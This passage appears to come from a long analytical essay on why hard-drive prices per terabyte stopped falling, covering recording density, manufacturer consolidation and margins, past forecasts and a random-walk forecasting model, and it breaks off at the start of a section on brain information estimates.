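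HAMR also has its own problem with grain size. *Influence of the Finite-size Effects on the Curie Temperature of L10-FePt* (2022) explains that the Curie temperature of iron-platinum depends strongly on grain size. Grains in a real coating always vary in size, so the same laser pulse makes some easier to remagnetize than others, which blurs the bit's edges. Trantham lists this among the obstacles to higher density, along with thermal noise in smaller read heads and the need to fly the head closer to the disk.

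A ten-platter 100 TB drive would require 10 TB per platter. Trantham's slides offer research ideas for reaching that capacity, such as recording three or more states in one place or arranging the grains in a regular order. The second idea still lacks a cheap manufacturing process. In *Library of Congress Storage Architecture Meeting 2026* (DSHR's Blog, 2026), Rosenthal concludes from HAMR's history that Seagate can overcome major technical problems but may take longer than it projects. That seems fair, so the dates in the table are best treated as the earliest ones.

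### How much of the price decline came from density

If a square inch of recording surface cost the same every year, density growth of 8% a year would lower the price per bit by 7.4% a year.

IBM's average price per bit fell 14% a year from 2012 to 2024, so a square inch must also have become cheaper. The two effects multiply, so the way to divide the decline between them is to compare logarithms:

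ln(1.08) / −ln(0.86) = 0.077 / 0.151 = 51%

Density therefore accounts for about half of the fall. The rest came from the price per square inch of disk, which must have dropped by about 7% a year (0.86 × 1.08 ≈ 0.93). The table applies the same method to earlier periods, using McCallum's retail prices up to 2014 and IBM's average in the last row.

| Period | Annual fall from density alone | Actual annual fall | Density's share |
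|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–1996 | 38% | 40% | 92% |
| 1996–2003 | 50% | 51% | 97% |
| 2003–2010 | 23% | 34% | 63% |
| 2010–2014 | 9% | 13% | 68% |
| 2012–2024 | 7% | 14% | 51% |

The last share depends heavily on the end date. It is 59% using the 2026 slides' figures of 8.5% and 13%, but only 31% using the 2024 slides' figures of 6% and 17%. Half is a reasonable middle figure.

From 1988 to 2010, density grew and the price of storage fell at compound rates of 61% and 42% a year. These rates imply that the price of a square inch of disk fell by 6.7% a year, almost exactly as fast as after 2012. On these figures, slower density growth accounts for nearly all of the slowdown in price decline, though the comparison is inexact because the earlier prices are retail and the later ones are an industry average.

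### Where the rest can come from

In *BIts per square inch vs. Dollars per GB* (2012), on DSHR's Blog, Rosenthal suggested three reasons why prices had fallen faster than density alone would explain: growing sales had spread fixed costs over more drives, manufacturing had improved, and competition had reduced profit margins. By 2012 all three trends seemed to him to have reversed. Sales were shrinking, HAMR was proving very hard to make, and mergers and the floods had raised margins. He expected little besides density to lower prices further.

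Yet the price per square inch of recording surface kept falling, probably because the average drive contained more of it. In IBM's figures, the average drive held ten times as much data in 2023 as in 2012, while the recording density of the best product not quite doubled. The average drive must therefore have had roughly five times the recording surface, as nearline drives with many platters replaced laptop drives with one or two small ones. Manufacturers earned only 65% more per drive over the same period.

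Adding platters to a drive lowers the cost per terabyte because the platters share one case, one motor and one set of electronics. Suppose those shared parts cost $40 and each platter, with its two heads, costs $12. A drive with five platters then costs $100, or $20 per platter. With ten it costs $160, or $16 per platter, a saving of 20%. With fourteen the cost per platter is $14.86, a further saving of only 7%. It can never fall below the $12 cost of the platter and its heads.

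Space inside the drive is the other constraint. In 2024 Lantz judged that drives had effectively no room for more heads and platters. Western Digital has since fit eleven platters by compressing the drive's internal mechanics and plans up to fourteen, and Toshiba plans twelve. But going from ten platters to fourteen adds only 40% to capacity, whereas going from five to ten doubled it. That 40% is a one-time gain, equal to a little over four years of density growth at 8% a year. Adding platters also slows access to each terabyte, because the same moving arm has to serve more data.

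The shift from small drives to large ones will also stop raising average capacity once almost every drive is large. Nearline models already make up over 60% of drives shipped, according to an estimate by the motor manufacturer Nidec that Tom's Hardware cites.

That leaves cheaper manufacturing and lower margins, and HAMR makes drives harder to manufacture cheaply. It needs a laser in every head and glass platters, because aluminum may deform under repeated heating. Lantz expects HAMR to raise density by 15% to 20% a year but to lower prices more slowly, and thought it would not be economical until drives reached about 40 TB. Seagate has now passed that capacity. The National Academies' *Current Data Storage Technologies* (2024), written to advise American intelligence agencies, describes a two- to fourfold reduction in cost over the next decade as reasonable. That is a decline of 7% to 13%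 a year.

### Did physics cause the flattening?

The timing is good evidence that slower growth in recording density slowed the fall in prices. Around 2003, density growth fell from 100% to 30% a year, and the annual decline in retail prices slowed from 51% to 34%. Density growth fell again around 2009 or 2010, and IBM's average price stopped falling at about the same time. Both slowdowns began before the 2011 Thai floods, so the floods cannot account for them.

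Density kept growing after 2011, but the price of a gigabyte nearly stopped falling. Backblaze paid an average of 4.4 cents per gigabyte in September 2011 and the same in September 2013. If density grew 10% a year and the price of a square inch of disk stayed the same, a gigabyte should have fallen to 3.6 cents. With that density growth, the price of a square inch had to rise by 21% to keep a gigabyte at 4.4 cents. By January 2015, density growth alone should have brought the price down to 3.2 cents, but Backblaze was paying 3.8. Physical limits explain why prices could no longer fall 40% a year, but the floods and higher margins are better candidates for why they did not fall at all between 2011 and 2013.

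Density and price tracked each other even less closely in later years. Density grew by only 2.6% a year from 2018 to 2023, yet IBM's average price fell 12% a year between 2019 and 2022. Then the highest drive density rose by 52% in two years, while the average price fell by just 5%. Part of that mismatch is delay, since HAMR drives were a small part of the industry's output in 2025 and cost more to build. Density determines how fast prices fall over a decade or more, but it is a poor predictor of prices over three or four years.

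Higher density lowers the price only if manufacturers pass on the saving. On the October 2026 call that 鲍 reported, Western Digital's chief financial officer said the company would not discount HAMR drives in any way. The company's average price per terabyte had risen 28% in a year.

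## Manufacturers' accounts and studies of mergers

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after production costs. A maker that spends $12 to produce a terabyte of storage and sells it for $16 has a gross margin of 25%. If its cost falls to $10 and it still charges $16, its margin rises to 37.5%. Flat prices can therefore mean that costs have stopped falling or that makers are keeping the savings, which is easier when they have few rivals.

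### From a dozen makers to three

From the 1990s to the early 2010s, more than ten makers, including Conner, Quantum, IBM, Maxtor and Fujitsu, fought price wars that kept profits thin, according to Huxiu. Most eventually sold to a rival or closed. Igami and Uetake (2019) track the industry's concentration in their slides *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics*. They use the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares in percent, which reaches 10,000 under a monopoly. The index was 806 in 1985, 2,459 in 2011 and 3,832 in 2013.

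Two deals caused the jump after 2011. In March 2011 Western Digital agreed to buy Hitachi's drive business for $4.3 billion, and in April Seagate announced that it would buy Samsung's. The deals left Toshiba as the only other maker.

The European Commission reviews mergers in the order companies notify them, and Seagate filed one day before Western Digital. The Commission approved Seagate's purchase of Samsung's hard drive business without conditions because it thought Samsung had put little pressure on its competitors. It then assessed Western Digital's purchase as if Seagate and Samsung had already merged, as the consultancy RBB explained in *European Commission clears Western Digital’s acquisition of Hitachi’s hard disk drive business* (2011). IT World Canada concluded that Western Digital would probably not have had to make any concessions if it had filed a day earlier.

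Western Digital had to sell a plant for 3.5-inch drives and the related intellectual property, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Western Digital wins European Union approval for Hitachi deal* (2011). It could not complete the Hitachi purchase until the European Commission had approved a buyer for the plant. The US Federal Trade Commission also required the sale of Hitachi's desktop drive assets to Toshiba, according to the website Australian Competition Law.

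*Mergers and innovation* (Bennato, Davies and colleagues, 2021) reports that China's Ministry of Commerce made Western Digital run Hitachi's business separately for two years and keep research spending at its earlier level. Seagate had to keep Samsung's business separate for only one year and spend at least $800 million a year on research, less than the $900 million or more it had been spending. Western Digital and Hitachi had duplicate production, marketing and sales operations and employed 80,767 people, compared with Seagate's 53,602, although the capacity they shipped differed by only 8%. The requirement to keep the businesses separate was meant to protect competition, but it probably kept Western Digital's costs up.

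The index shows a much more concentrated industry, although the European competition commissioner said the sale to a new owner would leave competition "fully restored". Concentration has increased further since then. Huxiu puts the 2025 revenue shares at about 47% for Seagate, 42% for Western Digital and 11% for Toshiba, which gives an index of about 4,100.

### What fewer makers should do to prices

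Igami and Uetake (2020) published the main economic study of this consolidation in *The Review of Economic Studies*. They used data from 1996 to 2016 on drive shipments, prices and market shares, and a monthly record of each maker's major decisions. The period included six mergers, five exits and one entry. With so few events, simple before-and-after comparisons would mean little, so they built a model of how makers compete and used it to simulate different merger rules.

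The first step is to estimate demand, treating every gigabyte as identical. The estimate is that customers buy about 1.04% more capacity when the price falls 1%. Makers also influence the price, so the estimate uses only price changes linked to the cost of the disks inside the drives.

Next, they assume Cournot competition, in which each maker decides how much capacity to produce, given what its rivals produce, and the price settles where buyers take the total. A maker with market share s then earns a margin over its marginal cost, the cost of producing one more gigabyte, of

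(P − c) / P = s / 1.04

A larger maker loses more revenue on its existing sales when extra output lowers the price, so it restricts its output more. The table applies the formula to makers of equal size.

| Number of makers | Margin over marginal cost | Price as a multiple of marginal cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19% | 1.24 |
| 4 | 24% | 1.32 |
| 3 | 32% | 1.47 |
| 2 | 48% | 1.93 |

Going from five equal makers to three raises the price by 19% if costs stay the same. Using the actual concentration in 2011 and 2013 gives 21%. That is a one-time increase, however. If costs fell by 13% a year, the price would return to its old level in about 16 months and then keep falling at 13% a year. The price decline would slow for a decade only if margins kept rising for that long or the mergers slowed the fall in costs.

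In each period of Igami and Uetake's model, at most one hard drive maker is selected at random to act. It can leave the industry, pay for an innovation that lowers its costs, offer to buy a rival or do nothing. A merged company keeps the higher of the two makers' productivity levels and may gain a further, random improvement. Igami and Uetake solve the game backward from a final date, when demand for drives ends, and choose the costs of merging and innovating that best explain what makers did.

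The incentive to innovate rises steeply as the number of makers goes from one to three, then mostly levels off. In the 2019 simulations, a rule that stops mergers once three makers remain produces 48.8 innovations over the whole period. Allowing mergers all the way to a monopoly reduces the total to 45.5, while stopping mergers at five makers raises it only to 49.9. A strict rule has little effect partly because makers that cannot sell themselves to a rival often close instead. The rule also makes investing less attractive, since owners can no longer count on selling a struggling company.

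In their 2016 draft, Igami and Uetake found that the best policy was to block mergers when five or fewer makers remained, which would have ruled out both of the 2011 deals. In the published article, they find that blocking them only once three remained is about right. However, they also found in the draft that the two policies had similar results for society, and in every version they find that a merger to two makers would do serious harm.

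The study cannot show whether five makers would have brought out denser drives sooner than three did. Its model treats Kryder's law as a trend that no maker's decision can speed up or slow down, and defines an "innovation" as an improvement in a maker's productivity relative to that trend. This is a large gap for explaining why prices flattened, because slower growth in recording density accounts for most of the long slowdown in price declines.

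Some of its other assumptions no longer hold. The 2016 draft did not model collusion and ruled out long-term contracts, but most large drives now sell under multi-year contracts. The 2019 version's main estimates assumed that demand would end in December 2025, but Western Digital alone had revenue of $3 billion in that quarter.

### What happened after the mergers

Bennato and colleagues compared the three surviving drive makers with companies that sold flash storage. They used the flash companies' records and the drive makers' earlier records to estimate what the drive makers would have done without the mergers. Research spending as a share of revenue was about 2.5 percentage points higher than estimated, while patents fell. Seagate introduced more new models and Western Digital fewer. Bennato and colleagues attribute this difference to the harsher conditions China imposed on Western Digital.

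The study measures prices by the Amazon price per gigabyte of newly released drives. When the effect of the mergers is dated from the second quarter of 2013, prices are an estimated 26% lower than they would have been without the mergers, but the 95% range runs from 56% lower to 24% higher. The study therefore found no evidence that the mergers raised prices, but it cannot rule out the 19% to 21% increase that the Cournot formula implies. Dating the effect from the second quarter of 2012 gives a larger and statistically significant fall, but that fall may reflect the end of the flood shortage rather than the mergers, because prices were unusually high in the months just before.

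Huxiu reports that profits did rise, with Seagate and Western Digital's operating margins going from 6% to 7% before the floods to 27% and 23% respectively in 2012, then staying between 11% and 16% for years afterward. Operating margin is the share of revenue left after research, overhead and production costs, so it is lower than gross margin. Combining these margins with IBM's average revenue per terabyte gives a rough estimate of manufacturers' full costs.

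| Year | Revenue per TB | Operating margin | Implied full cost per TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $100 | 6.5% | $94 |
| 2012 | $100 | 25% | $75 |
| 2015 | $51 | 13% | $44 |

On these figures, costs fell by about 10% a year between 2010 and 2012, but the average price did not change because manufacturers kept the whole saving as higher margins. From 2012 to 2015, costs fell by about 16% a year. Prices fell faster, by 20% a year, because margins were also coming down from their peak.

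The lasting rise in margins explains very little of the long slowdown. Raising the margin from 6.5% to 13% increases the price by 7.5% if the cost stays the same. If IBM's average had fallen by 39.4% a year from 2012, it would have been about $22 in 2015, less than half the actual $51. Most of that gap must come from costs falling more slowly than before.

Prices also continued to fall long after the industry shrank to three makers. IBM's average fell 16% a year from 2015 to 2022. Backblaze observed in 2022 that consolidation had not stopped its own cost per gigabyte from falling, but added that it was "impossible to say" what the cost would have been without consolidation. Three makers can stop passing on their savings, and even when they compete hard enough to pass them on, as they evidently did in those years, they can still charge more than five would have.

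### Seagate's costs and prices in fiscal 2026

Huxiu estimates that in Seagate's fiscal 2026, which ended on July 3, the company's cost per terabyte fell about 15% while its price per terabyte rose about 1%. Seagate's *Fiscal Q4 2026 Highlights* (2026) shows that revenue rose 34%, from $9.10 billion to $12.20 billion, and the cost of goods sold rose 12.5%, from $5.90 billion to $6.64 billion. Shipments cancel out when revenue is divided by cost, so the ratio of price to cost per terabyte rose 19% (1.34/1.125). Huxiu's figures imply the same increase (1.01/0.85).

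The split between price and cost depends on how much capacity Seagate shipped. Huxiu's figures hold only if shipments grew 32% to 33% for the year. That is plausible if growth was somewhat slower in the first half, since shipments grew 39% in the March quarter, according to the investor site Zacks, and 34% in the June quarter.

For the June quarter, Seagate's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) gives the capacity shipped, which allows a direct calculation.

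| Seagate | April–June 2025 | April–June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity shipped (exabytes) | 163 | 218 | +34% |
| Revenue per TB | $15.00 | $16.60 | +11% |
| Production cost per TB | $9.40 | $7.90 | −16% |
| Gross margin | 37.4% | 52.3% | +14.9 points |

The pattern holds. Seagate's costs were still falling at about the rate at which IBM's average price had fallen since 2012, but its prices had stopped falling and then begun to rise. If the company had kept its gross margin at 37.4%, it would have charged about $12.70 per terabyte in the June 2026 quarter instead of $16.60. (Seagate also sells some products other than hard drives, so the dollar figures are approximate.)

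The 2026 shortage explains only part of this. On the July call, Seagate's chief financial officer said the company had adopted its pricing strategy more than 12 or 13 quarters earlier, or around the first half of 2023. Its gross margin, adjusted for items such as share-based pay, had risen in each of the previous 13 quarters. Huxiu puts the margin at 18% in fiscal 2023 and attributes nearly all the increase since then to lower costs. If prices were flat over those three years, a rise in margin from 18% to 46% means costs fell by 34%, or 13% a year. Some of that fall was recovery from the slump, when factories spread their fixed costs over fewer drives. Even so, the flat industry average from 2022 to 2025 looks much more like a stall in prices than in costs.

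Weak competition may be the reason. Huxiu credits a shared "discipline" among manufacturers, who put profit ahead of market share after the mergers and did not restart the price wars. Seagate has kept its drive output flat since the last downturn, and Western Digital has not increased its output either. The two companies have nearly 90% of the market, so if both limit output while demand grows quickly, prices will rise whether or not they coordinate.

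Seagate and Western Digital also have innocent reasons to limit production. Building more drives barely lowers the cost per terabyte, and both companies remember having too much capacity. The number of makers has been the same since 2012, so it can't by itself explain why they passed on savings before 2022 and kept them afterward. Demand did change, and having only two large suppliers made it easier for them to profit from it. Western Digital had a gross margin of 54.1% in the June 2026 quarter without selling HAMR drives in volume, so better technology at Seagate cannot be the main explanation.

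### From personal computers to data centers

Over the same years, flash replaced hard drives in PCs and the faster hard drives that companies used in servers. Data centers kept buying hard drives for most of their data, and about 80% of what cloud companies store is still on them, according to Huxiu. Nearline drives' share of revenue has risen from 63% to 86%. Western Digital, which had owned the flash maker SanDisk, separated from it in February 2025 and now sells only hard drives.

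Cloud companies test new drives at length before ordering them. They judge a drive partly by the space and power it needs per terabyte, so they have little use for a cheap 1 TB model. Makers have responded by putting more disks and heads into each drive. On the July call, Seagate's chief financial officer estimated that the number of disks and heads the company used had grown by 15% to 20% in a year, while the number of drives was flat. In the December 2025 quarter, its average nearline drive held almost 23 TB, 22% more than a year earlier, according to a call transcript on Equibles.

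Most of the money goes into increasing density. Seagate's spending on plant and equipment more than doubled in fiscal 2026, from $265 million to $569 million, and its chief executive said most of the new tools were for the heads and disks of its next generations of drives. Its spending on product development rose only 4%, to $755 million, which is below the $800 million minimum that China imposed in 2011, even before adjusting for inflation. The company says its research is well funded, and it now has fewer kinds of drive to develop. Still, the large profits of 2026 have not led to a comparable increase in the research that would lower costs in the 2030s.

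Flash makers can stack more layers of memory on each silicon wafer and raise its output by about 30% a year without building a factory, according to Huxiu. A disk maker that wants to sell another drive has to produce another motor, case and set of heads, so disk makers can limit supply more easily than flash makers can.

The shift has also led data centers and other customers to pay different prices. Seagate shipped 218 exabytes in the June 2026 quarter. Data centers bought 195 of them for $2.9 billion, or about $15 per terabyte. Its other customers, including consumers and small businesses, paid $697 million for the remaining 23 exabytes, or about $30 per terabyte. Data centers were paying roughly 10% more per terabyte than a year earlier, and the other customers about a third more.

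## Past forecasts and statistical models of price decline

Data centers that fix drive prices for 2027 and beyond risk misjudging the market in those years. People have published forecasts about future drives for decades, and most of those made between 2000 and 2010 were far too optimistic.

### Forecasts of capacity

At least one forecast from the 1990s was too low. Slater (1998), in a column on PC hardware, expected disk capacity to grow 60% a year and mainstream PCs to have 100 GB disks by about 2005. Growth then sped up, and by 2002 the science writer Brian Hayes had replaced a 3 GB drive from 1997 with a 120 GB one.

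In an article for American Scientist, Hayes extended the trend of those five years and projected a 120 TB drive by about 2012. He checked the forecast in *Where's My Petabyte Disk Drive?* (2016). Four more doublings after 2012 would have produced a drive of almost two petabytes (2,000 TB), but the largest consumer drives held 10 TB and were just reaching shops. The forecast was about 200 times too high, although capacity had still grown 37% a year.

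Hayes thought the surge in density growth around 2000 needed more explanation than the slowdown. He attributed the surge to more sensitive read heads and then perpendicular recording, after which density growth returned to its pace of the 1970s and 1980s. The read heads are the better explanation, because perpendicular drives only arrived in 2005.

Hayes based his next forecast on a fifty-year baseline. Density had grown tenfold about every seven years, so he expected a petabyte drive in about 15 years, or around 2031, with "big error bars". That path requires a drive of about 215 TB in 2026, but the largest one holds 44 TB. The longer baseline did not help much because its average still included the surge.

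Manufacturers and industry groups made similar forecasts. Jain's *An Ode to Disk Drives* (2002) quotes a Wall Street Journal article on Seagate's expectations, and ASBIS's *Hitachi Plans 1-Terabyte Drive for 2007* describes Hitachi's. AIwire reported the industry consortium's 2014 roadmap, and IT Brew's *IEEE roadmap predicts 60 terabyte hard drives by 2028* (2024) covers a recent one from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers.

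| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Seagate, 2002 | Capacity up a thousandfold in a dozen or so years | Up about 80-fold in 14 years |
| Hitachi, mid-2000s | 25 TB at 4 terabits per square inch in about 2016 | 10 TB at a little over 1 terabit |
| Industry consortium, 2014 | 100 TB at 10 terabits per square inch by 2025 | 2.1 terabits in 2025, and 44 TB in 2026 |
| IEEE, 2024 | 40 TB by 2025 and 60 TB by 2028 | 44 TB in 2026; Seagate now plans 50 TB for 2028 |

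Short-range forecasts were more accurate. The article that Jain quotes also forecast a terabyte drive for a few hundred dollars within three or four years, and Hitachi planned such a drive for 2007, only a year or two later.

### Kryder and Kim's $40 drive

Mark Kryder, after whom Kryder's law is named, made the best-known price forecast after he left Seagate. Kryder and Kim (2009), in *After Hard Drives*, assumed that density would keep growing about 40% a year. On that assumption, a 2.5-inch drive with two disks would hold about 40 TB by 2020 and cost about $40, or $1 per terabyte. A news report on the study, *What Comes After Hard Drives?* (2009), gives "more than 14 TB" for the same $40, which is nearly $3 per terabyte. The 40 TB figure is more authoritative because it comes from the paper's own abstract, and The Register also used it.

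In December 2020 the cheapest hard drives cost about $19 per terabyte. Rosenthal's *Storage Media Update* (2020) quotes a typical price of $27. The forecast was therefore too low by a factor of about 19 to 27.

Capacity also fell short of the forecast. In 2014 The Register found that 2.5-inch drives held around 500 GB per platter, so density would have had to grow 85% a year to reach the 20 TB per platter that the forecast required by 2020. Two years after the target date, a reader commenting on *Backblaze Expects HDD Storage Costs to Hit One Cent per GB* complained that 2.5-inch drives had been stuck at 5 TB for some time. A reader comment is weak evidence, but it is very unlikely to be wrong by enough to make the forecast correct.

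A 500 GB drive cost about $100 in 2009, or $200 per terabyte. Kryder and Kim's forecast of $1 per terabyte in 2020 required prices to fall 38% a year, so it in effect extended the old trend. Prices actually fell 19% a year, to $19 per terabyte.

The paper did get its main conclusion right. It compared hard drives with 13 newer kinds of memory and found that few had any chance of matching disks on cost per terabyte by 2020. Flash did not match disks either. *Storage Media Update* quotes an estimate of about $85 per terabyte for the newest flash, even if it cost no more to make than the previous generation. But flash did not hit the technical limits that the news report said would stop it before 2020. Manufacturers stacked the memory cells in layers, and Micron was shipping 176-layer chips by November 2020.

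In 2021 the research firm Wikibon projected that consumer SSDs would be cheaper per terabyte than hard drives by 2026, according to theCUBE Research's *QLC Flash HAMRs HDD*. In August 2026 a data center SSD cost 18.6 times as much as a hard drive of the same capacity. Consumer SSDs cost less than data center models, but nothing suggests they came near the price of hard drives. DSHR's Blog reported in 2025 that Western Digital's Dave Landsman said SSDs cost six times as much per bit as hard drives and would continue to. The gap widened shortly afterward.

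### Forecasts of a slowdown

Some people predicted the slowdown. Eleven months before the Thai floods reached the factories, Newman (2010) told data center managers in *Budgeting for Disk Storage, 2010* that they could not count on prices falling at the old rate. He argued that perpendicular recording had reached its limit in 2008, and that the cost of parts such as platters and controller chips would not fall to make up for it. By then, he wrote, cost per byte was no longer falling as fast as it had in 2006 and 2008.

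Newman forecast the slope correctly but underestimated how long the slowdown would last. He expected HAMR or bit-patterned media to ease it in 2013 or 2014, but Seagate did not ship HAMR drives in volume until about a decade later.

Rosenthal's *Talk at Seagate* (2014) uses Preeti Gupta's graph to compare hard drive prices with their pre-2010 trend, extended to 2020. Actual prices departed from the trend in 2010 and were about seven times the trend price by 2014. The graph also projects future prices falling either 20% a year, as the industry expected, or 10% a year, which Rosenthal thought more realistic.

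Which line came closer depends on the price one uses:

| Price | Period | Annual fall |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest retail drive | May 2015 to December 2020 | 9% |
| Backblaze's average | January 2015 to November 2022 | 12% |
| IBM's industry average | 2015 to 2020 | 18% |

The actual rate of decline was between the two lines, except that prices for the cheapest retail drives fell slightly more slowly than the pessimistic line. IBM's figure includes the shift toward larger drives, so 10% was the better guess for someone buying the same kind of drive each year. This is the best forecast in the record, and the forecasters had only about four years of slower decline to work from.

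Rosenthal also used the same graph to project that by 2020 disk would be 100 to 300 times as expensive as it would have been under the old trend. *An Economic Perspective of Disk vs. Flash Media in Archival Storage* (Gupta, Wildani and colleagues, 2014) put the gap at 200 times. Rosenthal's second *Talk at Seagate* (2016) narrowed his range to 130 to 300 times.

These multiples depend heavily on the slope of the green line. If the gap grew from 7 times in 2014 to 300 times in 2020 while prices fell 10% a year, the old trend must have been a fall of about 52% a year, much steeper than the usual 40%. The figures for the 20% line imply almost the same rate. Measured from the 6 cents per gigabyte that Backblaze paid in January 2011, disk in December 2020 was about 45 times as expensive as it would have been if prices had fallen 40% a year, and about 300 times as expensive as if they had fallen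 50% a year.

The sevenfold gap of 2014 implies nearly flat prices only if they had previously been falling by about 40% a year. If they had been falling by 52% a year, as in the steep line, they could have then fallen by about 20% a year and still ended up seven times higher than the trend predicted. The graph is therefore good evidence of when the slowdown began, but weaker evidence that prices were flat.

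Rosenthal later became too pessimistic. In 2016 he guessed that prices would fall by less than 10% a year from then on, but Backblaze's average fell 11% a year from January 2017 to November 2022, and IBM's fell faster. In *Storage Media Update*, he conceded that the industry had kept cutting its cost per byte despite the pessimism he had expressed since 2012, and that it had done so for about four years without making the bits smaller.

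### Backblaze's two forecasts

Backblaze announced that the race to zero was over and suggested that prices could not go much lower. Over the next five years, its average price fell by about half. In November 2022, Backblaze wrote "We were wrong" about its suggestion.

Backblaze then forecast more precisely that hard drives would reach 1 cent per gigabyte by mid-2025. It meant a stable street price rather than a sale price, and expected to see it on 22 TB drives at about $220 or 24 TB drives at about $240. Reaching that price from 1.44 cents required a fall of about 13% a year, close to the rate Backblaze had seen since 2017.

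Prices narrowly missed the predicted 1 cent per gigabyte in mid-2025. A 24 TB Seagate drive was then on sale for $249, or about 1.04 cents per gigabyte, according to Tom's Hardware's *Store all the things for less with this $10-per-terabyte deal*, but its list price was $299, or about 1.25 cents per gigabyte. An external version cost $269.99, according to TechRadar's *Hurry! This $250 24TB Seagate Barracuda hard drive is too good*. The internal drive reached 1 cent per gigabyte on Black Friday, when TechRadar's *$0.01/Gigabyte* (2025) listed it at $239.99, its lowest price ever.

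Demand from AI companies later pushed prices up, and Neowin's *This Seagate BarraCuda 24TB CMR hard disk drive deal* then recommended the same model as a very good deal at $390. This was about 60% more than the forecast price.

### A random walk with drift

None of these forecasts came with a measured margin of error. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) worked out how large that margin should be, using price and cost records for 53 technologies that had become significantly cheaper, including transistors and beer.

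Their model treats the logarithm of the price, y, as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

In a random walk with drift, the log price changes each year by a constant amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock n. The typical size of a shock, its standard deviation, is K, the volatility. Shocks accumulate, so if a flood raises the price by 50% and no further shocks occur, the price resumes falling at its usual rate but remains 50% above its old path. The more common method fits a straight line through the log prices and treats every shock as temporary, so the forecast returns to the line.

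To forecast τ years ahead, one takes the latest log price and adds τ times the average yearly change over the last m years. The standard error of the forecast is

K × √(τ + τ²/m)

The first term under the root comes from future shocks, which accumulate year by year. The second comes from misestimating the drift. The resulting forecast error grows in proportion to the horizon and is larger when the record is short. K is also an estimate, so Farmer and Lafond compare forecast errors with Student's t distribution, which allows for more large errors than a normal distribution does.

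The hard drive data consist of 20 yearly prices. The logarithm of the price has a drift of −0.58 a year, equivalent to a 44% fall in price. Its volatility is 0.32, so in a typical year the fall could be anywhere from 23% to 59%.

A ten-year forecast based on all 19 yearly changes has a standard error of 1.25 in log terms, or a factor of 3.5 in either direction. If it uses only the last five changes, the factor is 5.8.

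Farmer and Lafond tested the model by using data up to past dates to forecast up to 20 years ahead, making more than 6,000 forecasts in all. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice as large as predicted. To match the observed errors, they had to assume that 63% of each underlying shock carries over into the next year's price change. At the longest horizons, progress also tended to be slower than forecast.

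By this standard, Kryder and Kim were somewhat unlucky. With correlated shocks, an eleven-year forecast based on the hard drive figures has a standard error of a factor of six, and the chance that the actual price is at least 19 times the forecast is about 1 in 17.

Using production data would probably not have improved the forecasts much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the model with Wright's law, in which costs fall as cumulative production grows. Wright's law was only slightly more accurate, and the two methods usually erred in the same direction.

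### How surprising were four flat years?

McCallum's retail prices from 1988 to 2010 have a drift of −0.54, almost the same as Farmer and Lafond's figure, so their parameters are a reasonable description of hard drives before 2011. Over four years the model forecasts a change in log price of

4 × (−0.58) = −2.32

or a fall of 90%. The standard error is

0.32 × √(4 + 16/19) = 0.70

If the price does not fall, the forecast will be too low by 2.32, or 3.3 standard errors. With 18 degrees of freedom, the chance of a forecast being too low by at least that much is about 1 in 500. If shocks are correlated, the standard error rises to 0.91 and the chance to 1 in 100.

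Prices did fall somewhat, however, which makes the years less surprising.

| Change in price over four years | Chance if shocks are independent | Chance if shocks are correlated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 500 | 1 in 100 |
| −37% (Backblaze, January 2011 to January 2015) | 1 in 120 | 1 in 36 |
| −49% (IBM's average, 2011 to 2015) | 1 in 65 | 1 in 23 |

A forecaster who noticed that the decline had already slowed would have been even less surprised. McCallum's prices fell 34% a year from 2003 to 2010. Using that drift, estimated from seven years of data, and the same volatility, the probability of four completely flat years is about 1 in 40, or 1 in 17 if shocks are correlated.

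These odds also overstate how surprising the flattening was, because AI Impacts singled out 2011 to 2015 for looking flat. Among 53 technologies with many four-year periods each, several runs with odds of 1 in 100 should occur by chance. Given the evidence available in 2015, bad luck, including a major flood, was a defensible explanation.

The old trend became much harder to defend later. If the price had gone back to falling 44% a year after January 2015, the gap left by the bad years would have been unremarkable by November 2022, because the margin of error widens over time. A gap that large would have had a chance of about 1 in 10 even with independent shocks. Instead, the gap kept growing, and under the old drift, a fall as small as Backblaze's, from 6 cents to 1.44 cents, has a chance of about 1 in 1,800 with independent shocks, or 1 in 200 with correlated shocks.

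The more likely explanation is that the drift changed. The formula assumes that μ and K stay the same throughout the record and the forecast. If μ changes, the forecast error grows every year in the same direction, and the stated margin is no longer valid. A longer record makes this worse because it gives a more precise estimate of a rate that no longer applies. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that such breaks occur in their data but do not model them, arguing that they are too small and too rare to ruin forecasts across many technologies. Even if they are right, a break could still ruin a forecast for hard drives alone.

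There is also a physical reason for hard drive prices to break from their trend. In his 2014 talk, Rosenthal described the long decline as a series of S-curves, one for each recording technology, in which progress starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. Together the curves look like a straight line on a logarithmic chart only if each new technology arrives on time. Perpendicular recording leveled off, and its successor, HAMR, was about fifteen years late.

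A forecaster who suspects a break in the trend can estimate the drift from recent data alone. Backblaze's prices over the four years to January 2015 had a drift of −0.11, which gives a forecast of 1.55 cents per gigabyte for November 2022. The long-run drift of −0.58 gives 0.04 cents. The company paid 1.44 cents. The forecast from the short record was accurate partly by luck, because with only four yearly changes and a volatility of 0.32, its standard error was a factor of nearly five.

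## Estimates of how much information a brain holds

The cost of storing a brain's information depends on the price per terabyte and the number of terabytes needed, which is much less certain. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom collected published estimates for a roadmap to brain emulation at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research center at Oxford. Most range from about a billion bits (125 megabytes) to 10²⁰ bits (12.5 million terabytes). One estimate, 10^8432 bits, is far more than an object the size of a brain could physically hold.

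The estimates differ so much mainly because they measure different things. The mathematician John von Neumann reached 10²⁰ bits by counting every nerve impulse in a lifetime, which measures the signals passing through a brain rather than the information it retains. Other estimates cover what people remember, what the connections between neurons could hold, what a computer would need to imitate a brain, or how much space images of brain tissue take up.

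### What people remember

Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research published an estimate in 1986 that did not require counting any part of the brain. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) explains that Landauer treated memory as a telephone line from the past to the future and measured how much information got through.

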